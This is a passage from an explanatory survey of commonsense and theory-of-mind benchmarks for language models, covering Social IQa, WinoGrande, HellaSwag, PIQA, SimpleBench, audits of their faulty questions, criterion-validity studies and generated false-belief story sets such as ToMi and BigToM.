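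Some of BERT's wrong answers on Social IQa fit the story but belong to the wrong person or the wrong moment. In one story, Aubrey is older and stronger than Alex but loses to Alex at arm wrestling. Asked how Alex would feel, BERT chose "ashamed", which suits Aubrey. In another, Remy is checking in at a hotel, and BERT predicted that Remy would next "arrive at a hotel". Sap and colleagues suspect that BERT had learned which words go together and was not reasoning about the situation.

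The Social IQa paper describes the benchmark's inferences as closely related to theory of mind, but the link is looser than in a false-belief task. None of the question types is about what a character believes. Nearly everyone who spills food wants to clean it up, so a model can predict that Alex will want to do so from what people usually do, without working out what Alex knows or thinks. A high score would be better evidence that a model knows how people typically behave than that it can follow one person's beliefs when they are false.

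Training on Social IQa also improved BERT's scores on other benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on Social IQa before training it on pronoun questions raised its average score on the 273 Winograd sentences from 65.5% to 69.6%. On COPA, a test of everyday causes and effects, the average rose from 75.0% to 80.1%. Training first on SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset of about the same size, helped less on COPA, so the benefit did not come only from extra practice at multiple choice.

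### What pretraining supplies on its own

All of the BERT and RoBERTa scores above come from fine-tuned models. In *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision*, Loureiro and Jorge (2022) point out that such scores do not directly measure what a model learned in pretraining. They prefer to have the model fill a gap in a statement such as "A pen is used for ___", though this works only for answers in the model's vocabulary. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) also separates what BERT learns in pretraining from what it learns to use in fine-tuning, and concludes that pretraining supplies some commonsense knowledge.

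Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured this on seven existing or adapted tests, including the Winograd sentences, SWAG and HellaSwag. They rewrote every option as a complete passage and scored it with each model, without fine-tuning. A passage's score is its average log-probability per word, as in the ice-cream example, and the model's answer is the passage with the highest score. GPT and GPT-2 compute each word's probability from the words before it, while BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a 2019 alternative to BERT) use all the other words in the passage.

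Averaged over all the tests, guessing gives 41.6% and people scored 94.5%. GPT scored 53.7%, the larger of two GPT-2 versions 56.4%, BERT-large 59.5%, XLNet-large 59.6% and RoBERTa-large 67.0%. The models therefore gained some relevant knowledge from pretraining, but fine-tuning added a great deal. RoBERTa got 69.3% of the Winograd sentences right without fine-tuning, compared with 83.1% and 90.1% after fine-tuning on similar questions.

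Zhou and colleagues then edited some questions slightly so that the right answer should change. A model that prefers "People usually like wealth" to "People hardly like wealth" should also prefer "People hardly hate wealth" to "People usually hate wealth". They counted a model as consistent if it got both versions right or both wrong, which would happen half the time by guessing. RoBERTa was consistent on 44% of the pairs made by replacing a word, 33% of those made by deleting one and 29% of those made by adding one. It scored below 50% because it tended to keep its original choice after the right answer had changed. Each type of change had only 75 pairs, but every model in the study scored below 50% on these three types.

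Larger models achieved higher zero-shot scores. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They also recorded which answer Gopher assigned the highest probability when it was given only the answer choices, without the story or question. If the choices contain no giveaways, this answers-only score should be close to chance. The last column shows Gopher's score with 64 worked examples in the prompt.

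| Test | Chance | Answers only | Zero-shot | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 79.3% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 74.6% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

Gopher scored only seven points higher on PIQA when given the goal than when given the answers alone, though PIQA looks like one of its best results. Much of the apparent progress with size also occurred without the goal. Between the smallest model in the Gopher family, with 44 million parameters, and Gopher itself, the zero-shot score rose by 18 points and the answers-only score by 13.

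Hoffmann and colleagues treat success from the answers alone as a sign that a model is using surface cues. For PIQA that may be too harsh, because some solutions are absurd whatever the goal. A model that rejects inflating a tin can, without knowing that the goal is to make a pillow, may still be using physical knowledge. This is less of a problem for Social IQa, where Gopher scored only three points above chance from the answers alone. Its full score of 50.2% therefore mostly reflects reading the story, though it was much lower than the 84% that people scored.

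One remedy they recommend is to score each answer by how much the question raises its probability:

PMI = log [P(answer given the question) / P(answer alone)]

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.02 with or without the question, and gives another a probability of 0.001 without the question and 0.01 with it. The first answer ranks higher by probability, but the second ranks higher by pointwise mutual information (PMI), because the question makes the second answer ten times more likely and doesn't change the probability of the first.

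A 7-billion-parameter model scored from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, depending on the combination of prompt and scoring rule. Its scores on Social IQa varied less, from 43.9% to 48.5%, and rewriting the questions as statements made the most difference there.

UNICORN, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, still beat Gopher's zero-shot scores by more than ten points on all four tests. At least two things besides a lack of common sense contribute to this gap. One is familiarity with the format. Sixty-four examples raised Gopher's score on Social IQa by seven points, and so few examples can hardly contain the knowledge needed to answer nearly 2,000 other questions. They more likely helped Gopher with the form of the answers, which would mean that its zero-shot score understated the knowledge it had from pretraining.

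Fine-tuning also teaches a model the quirks of a dataset. When given only the answer choices from Social IQa, fine-tuned BERT scored 45.5%, whereas the far larger Gopher, which was not fine-tuned, scored 36.3%. Some of the advantage of fine-tuned models therefore comes from patterns in the answers that are unrelated to social situations. The zero-shot score is a better guide to what a model learns in pretraining, provided that it is reported with the answers-only score and a description of the prompt.

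Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated how many parameters a model would need to match people if only its size changed. They estimated 1.4 trillion for HellaSwag, about 100 trillion for PIQA and more than a billion billion for Social IQa, where accuracy rose by only about two points for each tenfold increase in size. These estimates extend a straight line far beyond the data and do not account for later changes in training, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, but they explain why Social IQa looked so hard to improve on at the time. GPT-3 also did poorly on it, scoring 55% in *Neural Theory-of-Mind* (2022).

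Researchers still use these datasets. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open-weight models on PIQA and Social IQa and on repaired versions. One repaired version keeps only about 1,300 of the roughly 2,000 Social IQa validation questions.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench, which appeared in 2024, tests instruction-tuned and reasoning models on trick questions about everyday situations. Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, created it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark in *SimpleBench* as having 213 questions with six options each. The questions cover space, time, social cues and misleading wording. In an invented example, a man balances three eggs on the roof of his car, drives an hour to work on a motorway and adds two more eggs when he parks. Adding the numbers gives five eggs on the roof, but common sense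 suggests there are only two, because the first three would have fallen off during the drive.

Each model answers every question five times, and the reported score is the average. The prompt describes the model as always picking "the most realistic answer", a hint to look beyond the arithmetic. Most of the questions are private to limit contamination.

In September 2024 SimpleBench announced that people could score over 90% while leading models scored below 50%. The measured human average turned out lower, at 83.7%, but was still twice the best early scores. Since then models have closed the gap:

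| Test-taker | Date of model or listing | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 41.4% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

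The scores up to November 2025 come from SimpleBench's leaderboard. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark records, reported Claude Fable 5's result when it took first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The September 2026 scores come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September. The introduction on the project's page, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, names Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, and ranks people above every model tested, a claim that is now out of date given the September scores.

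The leaderboard combines all the topics into one score, so it does not show how well a model handles the social questions. The comparison with people is also rough. Nine native English speakers answered 25 questions each, or 225 in all, which gives their average a margin of error of about five points even before allowing for differences between individuals. Claude Fable 5.1 leads them by 2.9 points, which is within that margin. The best models of September 2026 score about the same on these questions as a small group of ordinary people, while the best models of two years earlier scored half as much.

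## Audits of the commonsense datasets and of what their scores predict

A partial-input test removes information a person would need to answer a question, such as the story or half of the sentence, and checks whether a model still beats chance. In one such test, BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG from the endings alone. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, trace the method to 2018 studies of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models in those studies did fairly well after seeing only the second sentence.

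Researchers have since run such tests on several commonsense datasets. They have also rescored the datasets, reworded them and checked their questions by hand. Some of the faults they found make models look better than they are, and others make them look worse.

### Winograd sentences with the nouns removed

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and then tested it on sentences with parts removed. In one version they deleted both nouns, so that "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

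They also changed the scoring so that a model earns credit only if it gets both sentences of a pair right. This twin scoring lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%.

| What RoBERTa could read | Single sentences correct | Both twins correct |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd, full sentence | 90% | 79% |
| Winograd, nouns removed | 61% | 40% |
| Winograd, pronoun part only | 65% | 34% |
| WinoGrande, full sentence | 71% | 58% |
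| WinoGrande, nouns removed | 53% | 31% |
| WinoGrande, pronoun part only | 53% | 22% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The top row covers 136 Winograd pairs. The two scores imply that RoBERTa got both twins right in 108 pairs and exactly one right in the other 28. Because twins have opposite answers, it must have chosen the same noun for both sentences in those 28 pairs, despite the changed word. Ordinary scoring marks each sentence separately, so it gives half credit for each of these pairs.

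RoBERTa also solved 40% of the Winograd pairs with the nouns deleted, 15 points above chance. It still solved 34% when Elazar and colleagues left out the sentences that human readers had flagged as solvable by word association, so the readers had missed some clues. RoBERTa solved the trophy pair from either fragment, perhaps because the example is widely quoted and the model had memorised it. Elazar and colleagues also report that GPT-3's training text included some of the Winograd questions, so memorisation may have raised its score too.

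As with PIQA's answers, though, success on these fragments can involve some common sense. Given the options "trophy" and "suitcase", a person could work out that the trophy is probably what "doesn't fit into" something, because suitcases are containers.

WinoGrande contained fewer clues, presumably because the AFLite filter had removed many of them. But AFLite had also removed one question from many twin pairs, and the questions left without a twin were easier. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole validation set and 71.5% on the 568 questions that still had a twin.

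Elazar and colleagues then tested what BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a 2019 variant of BERT) knew before any fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the twins, so a model had to choose "large" or "small" for "the trophy is too ___" and again for "the suitcase is too ___". The largest ALBERT did best on WinoGrande, with 21% of pairs right, and the large RoBERTa got 12.5%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models were performing at random.

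RoBERTa got 55% of the single sentences right but only 12.5% of the pairs, so it must have chosen the same word for both twins in about 85% of pairs. Random guessing would do that half the time. In most pairs, RoBERTa seems to have chosen one word largely regardless of which noun came before it.

"Random" is too strong a description of the results on the Winograd sentences. The largest ALBERT solved 58% of those pairs without fine-tuning, and 55% with the flagged sentences removed. Elazar and colleagues gave this less weight because they had found so many clues in the Winograd set, though the fine-tuned RoBERTa had reached only 34% on the same sentences from those clues. Memorisation could account for some of the difference between Winograd and WinoGrande. Elazar and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that models did badly on WinoGrande because its sentences are often unnatural.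 One begins "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property".

They also trained models on growing amounts of WinoGrande data and saw only slow improvement. They think there are too many everyday facts for a model to learn from a training set. The sentence about properties might teach a model that steel is hard, but it would teach it nothing about styrofoam. They recommend using WinoGrande only for testing, so that the score reflects what the model had already learned.

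### HellaSwag without its questions

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, ran ten open-weight models on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions, first normally and then with only the four endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The pattern was similar when filler text beginning "Lorem ipsum dolor" replaced the question.

Qwen 2.5 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose the right ending 84% of the time with the question and 62% without it. Guessing would give 25%. Contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for the high score without the question, because a model that had memorised the answers would mostly repeat right choices, and models often repeated wrong ones too. Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, picked the same wrong ending with and without the question 26% of the time.

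Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure commonsense reasoning and that people should stop using it in its current form. Their figures leave some room for a milder view. Including the question changed Qwen's answer from wrong to right on 24% of the dataset and from right to wrong on only 2%. Those results come from comparing the probabilities of the endings, and the scoring method also matters. When OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, was given all four endings together and wrote the number of its choice, removing the question lowered its accuracy from 86% to 50%, which is still twice the chance level.

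To find out why the endings give so much away, Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, inspect every question. It found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5% of them, so a model can often do better by spotting bad text than by thinking about what happens next. The length of the endings is also a clue. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest, but 59% when a wrong one was.

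Other faults lower scores. Claude judged another ending as good as the official answer in 21.1% of the questions, and it disagreed with the official answer in 3.7%. These are rough estimates because they depend on one model's judgement. Claude also labelled 96% of the video-caption prompts ungrammatical, but those prompts often stop partway through a sentence by design, so that figure may be a poor measure of their quality. Chizhov and colleagues also cite a 2023 check of 300 questions, from which Edwin Chen estimated that 36% of HellaSwag contained errors.

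Chizhov and colleagues kept the questions that passed a series of filters and released them as GoldenSwag. They removed questions with:

- a nonsensical or ungrammatical prompt or correct ending, or grammatical errors in the wrong endings
- a disputed official answer, several good endings or none
- endings of very different lengths
- a correct ending that at least seven of the ten models could pick without the question.

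The filtering left 1,525 questions, about 15% of the original set. The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the smaller ones scored lower. Without the question, the smaller models now scored below chance. But the last filter had removed the questions these same models could answer that way, so a test on models not used in the filtering would be more convincing.

Song and Park look for faulty questions by replacing the wrong answers with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. If several models still get a question wrong, a person checks whether the official answer is mistaken. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the flagged questions overlapped with errors that experts had already marked. The method finds errors in the answer key rather than the clues in the options that a partial-input test finds.

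Neither method detects a model that reads the whole question but depends on its exact wording. *WinoWhat* tests for this by paraphrasing WinoGrande's validation questions, which it sorts by the kind of everyday knowledge they require. It also checks whether models had memorised the originals. A model that relies on a sentence's meaning should do about equally well on the original and the paraphrase, but a later comparison of 23 models found that the paraphrases change which models score higher.

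### Faulty questions in Social IQa

The main problem with Social IQa is its questions. For *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025), two researchers supervised by a third reviewed all 1,954 questions in the development set and judged 576 (29.5%) to be faulty. Most of these, 361, had problems of meaning, such as answers that attributed an action to the wrong person or got the order of events wrong, or questions too vague to have a single answer. Another 130 had implausible or socially odd answers, and 85 had mechanical faults such as duplicated options or broken sentences.

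Every model did better on the questions that remained:

| Model | All 1,954 questions | The 1,378 without faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023 version) | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 81% | 90% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 80% | 92% |

Judging by its row in the table, o1-preview agreed with the official answer on only about half of the faulty questions, and these accounted for roughly 70% of its errors. It scored no better than GPT-4 on the full set but slightly better on the clean set. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie "saturation" when it is near the highest score the test allows, and "stagnation" when it may come from faults in the test or from the limits of current models. Readers can seldom tell the two apart from a leaderboard alone.

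Some of the improvement may come from how the audit worked. Mousavi and colleagues used surprising model answers to look for possible errors in the dataset. If the reviewers looked harder at questions that models had missed, removing the faulty ones would raise scores even if the remaining questions were no cleaner. The team reviewed every question, which limits this problem, but they don't report a review by people without access to the models' answers.

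They also describe o1-preview's 92% as better than human accuracy. But the 87% they use for humans is for the full development set, including the faulty questions. People would probably also do better on the clean questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the model outperformed them.

Mousavi and colleagues do not think the higher scores show better reasoning. They had GPT-4o reword each clean question in five ways and ran the models again. Every model's scores changed noticeably, although the meaning was supposed to stay the same. They take this to mean that high scores depend on particular wording. The concern is reasonable, but they checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, so some of the changes in score could come from rewordings that altered the question.

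The audit also covered two smaller tests, ToMi and FauxPas-EAI. In ToMi, a set of machine-generated false-belief stories, 50 of the 600 questions had the wrong official answer. About 30% of the responses marked wrong were correct but less specific than the marking scheme required, such as naming the room an object was in instead of the box. Correcting the data and the marking raised GPT-4's score from 70% to 85%. In FauxPas-EAI, which has 44 stories about tactless remarks and matched controls, the reviewers found problems in four stories, and removing them raised GPT-4's score only from 82% to 84%.

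### When people disagree about the answer

Even a clearly written question may have no answer that everyone accepts. According to Mousavi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Palta and others examined 250 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA and found problems with more than 22% of them. People rated how plausible each answer was, and the answer they rated highest was sometimes not the official one, often because the question was ambiguous or the options did not fit it. When the top two answers had similar ratings, people were more likely to disagree about which was best, and language models tended to do poorly.

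Gevers and Daelemans also cite Kejriwal and colleagues' 2024 audit of noise in human-labelled commonsense benchmarks to support the point that subjective questions lead to unstable labels. They cite Nguyen, Watts and Whiting's large comparison of people and language models (2026) as evidence that answers vary between populations. An answer that is common sense to the crowdworkers who wrote a dataset may therefore be less obvious to other populations.

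Suppose a question says that Sam arrives at a party in a costume and finds everyone else in ordinary clothes, and asks how Sam feels. Suppose also that 60% of people answer "embarrassed", 35% "amused" and 5% "angry". The dataset records "embarrassed" as correct because most people chose it, though nothing else in the story makes "amused" wrong.

On a test made entirely of such questions, an average person would score 60%, while a model that always predicted the most popular answer would score 100%. The model would be better at predicting the majority than the people who said "amused", which is a useful social skill, but it wouldn't understand Sam any better than they did. A model that answered "amused" would get no credit, the same as one that answered "angry".

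Human baselines can hide this disagreement. The human scores for CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande come from majority votes, which cancel out much of the variation between individuals. An alternative is to compare the probability a model gives each of the three answers with the share of people who chose it. By that standard, a model that put 60% on "embarrassed" and 35% on "amused" would do better than one that was certain of "embarrassed".

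How much this matters depends on the question. Some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on what crowdworkers think, such as whether you can make a pillow by inflating a tin can. In a well-written false-belief story, what the character saw determines the answer, so there is less room for legitimate disagreement. Social IQa's questions about feelings and wishes leave much more room, so a gap of a few points between a model and people on such a set is weak evidence of which understands people better.

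### Whether the scores predict anything else

A flawed test can still rank models in the right order if its flaws affect them all about equally, even though the scores themselves are wrong. In August 2026 Gevers and Daelemans reported a study of criterion validity. They checked whether models that do well on commonsense benchmarks also do well on other tasks that seem to need common sense, and whether repairing a benchmark makes it better at predicting performance on those tasks.

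The study tested 23 open-weight models from six families: OPT, Pythia, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. The models came out between 2022 and 2024 and have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each was tested on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, and on a repaired version of each benchmark. The repaired versions of WinoGrande (called WinoWhat) and PIQA reword the original questions, while those of HellaSwag (called GoldenSwag) and Social IQa remove flawed questions.

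Gevers and Daelemans then tested the models on eight other tasks. The last column of the table shows whether adding commonsense scores helped predict the results for a model family left out when fitting the prediction formula (the method is described below). "Mixed" means the answer depended on whether they measured accuracy or macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each answer category so that a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. For TimeDial they used only accuracy.

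| Task | What the model has to judge | Questions | Helped prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character with a mistaken belief thinks | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether events are physically plausible | about 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Yes, but less |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 | Mixed |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | 64 | Mixed |
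| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | Yes, accuracy only |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

The basic measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The repaired benchmarks predicted the other tasks no better than the originals did. GoldenSwag, the filtered Social IQa and the reworded PIQA ranked the models much as the originals did, so their predictions could hardly differ. WinoWhat did change the ranking, but it predicted the other tasks less well. Its correlation with the false-belief task was .35, compared with .88 for the original WinoGrande.

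That counts against the assumption that a cleaner test must be a better one. It doesn't prove that WinoWhat is the worse test of common sense, because rewriting a question may change the mix of abilities it requires. WinoGrande and the false-belief stories may also reward some of the same abilities, such as general fluency with short stories, that have little to do with reasoning about minds. The false-belief task is also text-based, and models that pass such stories can fail slightly altered ones.

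Across the eight tasks, commonsense scores had significant positive correlations mostly with False Beliefs and TRIP, and with SARC7 when it was measured by accuracy. Some correlations with Implicature were negative, so models with higher commonsense scores tended to do worse on it. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by about six places on average. Shuffling the 23 models at random would give an average difference of between seven and eight places, so commonsense scores would be little help in choosing a model for one of these tasks. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared at most one model.

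### Separating common sense from general ability

Large, well-trained models tend to beat small ones on almost any test, so WinoGrande and the false-belief task could rank models similarly even if they shared nothing beyond this general advantage. To account for this, Gevers and Daelemans also gave the models three control tests: grammar questions from BLiMP, mathematics and logic questions from a corrected version of MMLU, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Scores on the control tests also predicted scores on some of the tasks. In particular, mathematics and logic scores correlated with false-belief scores, although solving algebra problems doesn't require working out what a character believes.

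A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that such background factors can explain:

1. Rank the models on the commonsense benchmark and on the other task.
2. Estimate where each model should rank on both from its size, its family and its control scores.
3. Subtract each estimate from the actual rank, which shows how far the model did better or worse than expected.
4. Correlate these differences.

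Suppose a model ranks fifth on WinoGrande when we would expect it to rank ninth based on its size, family and control scores. If WinoGrande measures a specific ability that is also used to answer false-belief questions, the model should do better than expected on those questions too.

None of these partial correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Eight benchmarks and eight tasks make 64 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance without the correction. But the study had little chance of detecting anything except a very strong relationship, because adjusting for family leaves only the differences among models of the same family, and each family had between two and five models. Some partial correlations stayed large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP. The result therefore leaves a specific link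 unproven but does not rule it out.

In the other approach, Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families, used it to predict the scores of the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. They compared a formula that used only model size and control scores with one that also used commonsense scores. R² measures the quality of the predictions. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for anything worse.

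Adding the commonsense scores raised R² from about −.28 to .48 for accuracy on False Beliefs and from .04 to .45 for TRIP. The highest R² for Presupposition was .24. R² was negative for CEI and SARC7 with every formula, so SARC7's earlier correlations did not carry over to new families.

These gains look better partly because the comparison was weak. For False Beliefs, size and control scores alone gave worse predictions than the plain average. Two of the three control tests contain difficult mathematics or science, and models this small may score close to chance on them. If so, the controls would be a poor measure of general ability, and commonsense benchmarks could improve the predictions just by measuring general ability at a more suitable level of difficulty.

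The results of the two analyses don't conflict, because the partial correlations leave out differences between families, whereas the predictions for an unseen family depend on patterns that hold across families. Together they suggest that commonsense scores help predict performance on false-belief and physical-plausibility questions, but they don't show whether common sense is the reason. Gevers and Daelemans suggest a simpler explanation, which is that these two tasks resemble the benchmarks in requiring the model to pick the option consistent with a described situation.

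The study found little sign that the benchmarks measure separate kinds of common sense. If they did, Social IQa should have best predicted results on the social tasks, and HellaSwag and PIQA results on the tasks about events and objects. Over the whole study, however, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas. PIQA had the highest average correlation with accuracy on the eight tasks, at .38, while Social IQa's was .28. A high Social IQa score is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at social reasoning in particular.

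The small task sets add to the uncertainty. CEI has only 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and even a perfect predictor of social skill would correlate poorly with it. All the tests also used the probabilities that models assigned to fixed answers, which makes them comparable but differs from how people use these models.

The study includes no reasoning models and no systems close to the strongest of late 2026. Repeating it with those systems would be difficult, because a correlation needs models that differ from one another, and on a saturated benchmark most differences in rank come from chance and faulty questions.

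## Belief-tracking stories generated in bulk

Writing false-belief stories by hand is slow, and models may already have been trained on the published ones. A program can generate thousands of new stories in seconds. It can also produce the correct answer to every question, because its rules determine what happens in each story and which characters are there to see it.

### How a program gets the answers

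The table follows a story from ToMi, a dataset released in 2019. The program tracks where the object is, where each character thinks it is, and where each character thinks the others think it is.

| Event | Banana's real place | Where Nathan thinks it is | Where Nathan thinks Noah thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah enters the garden | | | |
| Nathan enters the garden | | | |
| Evelyn likes the pumpkin | | | |
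| The banana is in the basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Nathan leaves the garden | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Noah moves the banana to a suitcase | Suitcase | Basket | Basket |

A move changes the records only of the characters in the room, so Nathan's stay the same when Noah moves the banana. The program can then read the answers to four kinds of question from its records:

- Reality: where is the banana now? In the suitcase.
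- Memory: where was it at the beginning? In the basket.
- First-order belief: where will Nathan look for it? In the basket.
- Second-order belief: where does Nathan think Noah will look for it? In the basket, although Noah would really look in the suitcase.

If Nathan left after the move instead, both belief answers would be "suitcase", and the story would be a true-belief control. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, by Le, Boureau and Nickel, describes a generator that discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories.

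ToMi replaced a dataset introduced the year before in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018), which also generated stories from templates based on the Sally-Anne test. All the models tested on the earlier dataset failed, and adding random sentences to the test stories lowered accuracy further. But the stories were so formulaic that a model trained on them could learn which sentence pattern went with which answer. For instance, if a character left in the fifth sentence of every false-belief story and of no other story, a model could answer with the first container whenever the fifth sentence described an exit, without tracking anyone's beliefs. In ToMi, Le and colleagues made such rules harder to learn by varying the order of events and inserting distractors such as Evelyn's pumpkin.

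The audit of Social IQa and ToMi showed that generated answers can still be wrong, for instance when the text leaves out something the rules assume. Researchers have corrected some of ToMi's second-order answers and added sentences stating which room each container is in.

### GPT-3's mistakes

In 2022 *Neural Theory-of-Mind* reported tests of three sizes of GPT-3 on Social IQa and ToMi. The researchers put worked examples of the same question type in the prompt and took the answer the model gave the highest probability as its response.

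On Social IQa, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 55%, more than 30 points below people and more than 20 below the best fine-tuned model. Raising the number of examples from 10 to 35 added only one point. GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main character than about anyone else, and it often confused one character with another. In one story, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children. When asked what Tracy will want to do next, GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which suits Aubrey. BERT had made the same kind of mistake with the arm wrestlers. Some of the shortfall came from faulty questions that auditors later found.

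On ToMi, GPT-3 correctly answered 90–100% of the factual questions, which ask where an object is or was, but at most 60% of the belief questions, which ask where someone would look for it. Guessing would give 50% on the belief questions, and the smaller versions of GPT-3 never got above 55% on them.

Many of GPT-3's errors came from naming the object's latest location. In one story, Jackson moves some beans from a treasure chest to the pantry after James leaves the playroom, and GPT-3 predicted that James would look in the pantry. A model that always names the latest location gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. GPT-3's true-belief accuracy peaked with four examples in the prompt and then fell. With more than eight, it did about equally badly on both kinds of question, because the extra examples made it name the latest location less often without giving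 it a better method.

### Linking what people see, believe and do

ToMi's stories are stilted, and its questions cover only where people will look for things. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built a more natural set, BigToM, in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They began with a causal template in which what a person sees affects what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together lead to action. GPT-4 then filled in the template one sentence at a time.

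In one story a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. GPT-4 also wrote a sentence in which Noor sees the swap, one in which she doesn't, and the action she would take in each case. By including or leaving out sentences, the researchers made 25 versions of each of 200 stories, or 5,000 test items. Their main results cover three kinds of inference:

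- From perception to belief: the story says whether Noor saw the swap, and the model says what she thinks is in the pitcher.
- From perception to action: the story gives the same information, and the model says what she will do.
- From action to belief: the story says only what the character does, and the model works out what she must believe. For example, an octopus opens an oyster that turns out to have no pearl, and a diver named Mei then swims down to collect it. She presumably still expects a pearl.

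A model gets credit for a false-belief story only if it also gets the true-belief version right. The table shows zero-shot results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on stories that did not state the character's initial belief.

| Inference | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception to belief | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Perception to action | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| Action to belief | 86% | 53% | 40% |
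| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People also find the last inference hard, scoring 82% on the true-belief stories and 72% on the false-belief ones. An action is often weak evidence of what someone has noticed. But GPT-4's scores imply that in about 59% of the stories it attributed the same belief to the character in both versions, even though she acted differently in each.

The human participants had seen a demonstration, so giving the model one worked example makes the comparison fairer. GPT-4 then got both versions right 98% of the time when predicting actions and 53% of the time when inferring beliefs from actions. Most of the other models did badly even on the easier inferences. GPT-3.5 got 12.5% of the false-belief action questions right. When a story stated the initial belief, for example that Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk, models often repeated it even after she had watched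 the swap.

GPT-4 wrote the sentences it was later tested on, which could have given it an advantage. Gandhi and colleagues checked for this with a set written by Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did.

### Higher orders and false messages

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended ToMi's method to fourth-order beliefs, with questions about where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks an object is. Its stories have five characters and average 26 lines, with about seven containers each, compared with nine lines and two containers in ToMi.

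In half of the stories, characters spread false information after leaving the room. Each story comes with the assumptions that a listener believes a speaker only if the speaker left the room later than the listener, and that speakers expect everyone to believe them. In one story, Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella leave a workshop in that order. Before leaving, Isabella puts a pear in a red treasure chest. Aiden then announces that the pear is in a blue drawer. Charlotte believes him because she left before he did. Isabella left after him and doesn't believe him, but Aiden thinks she does.

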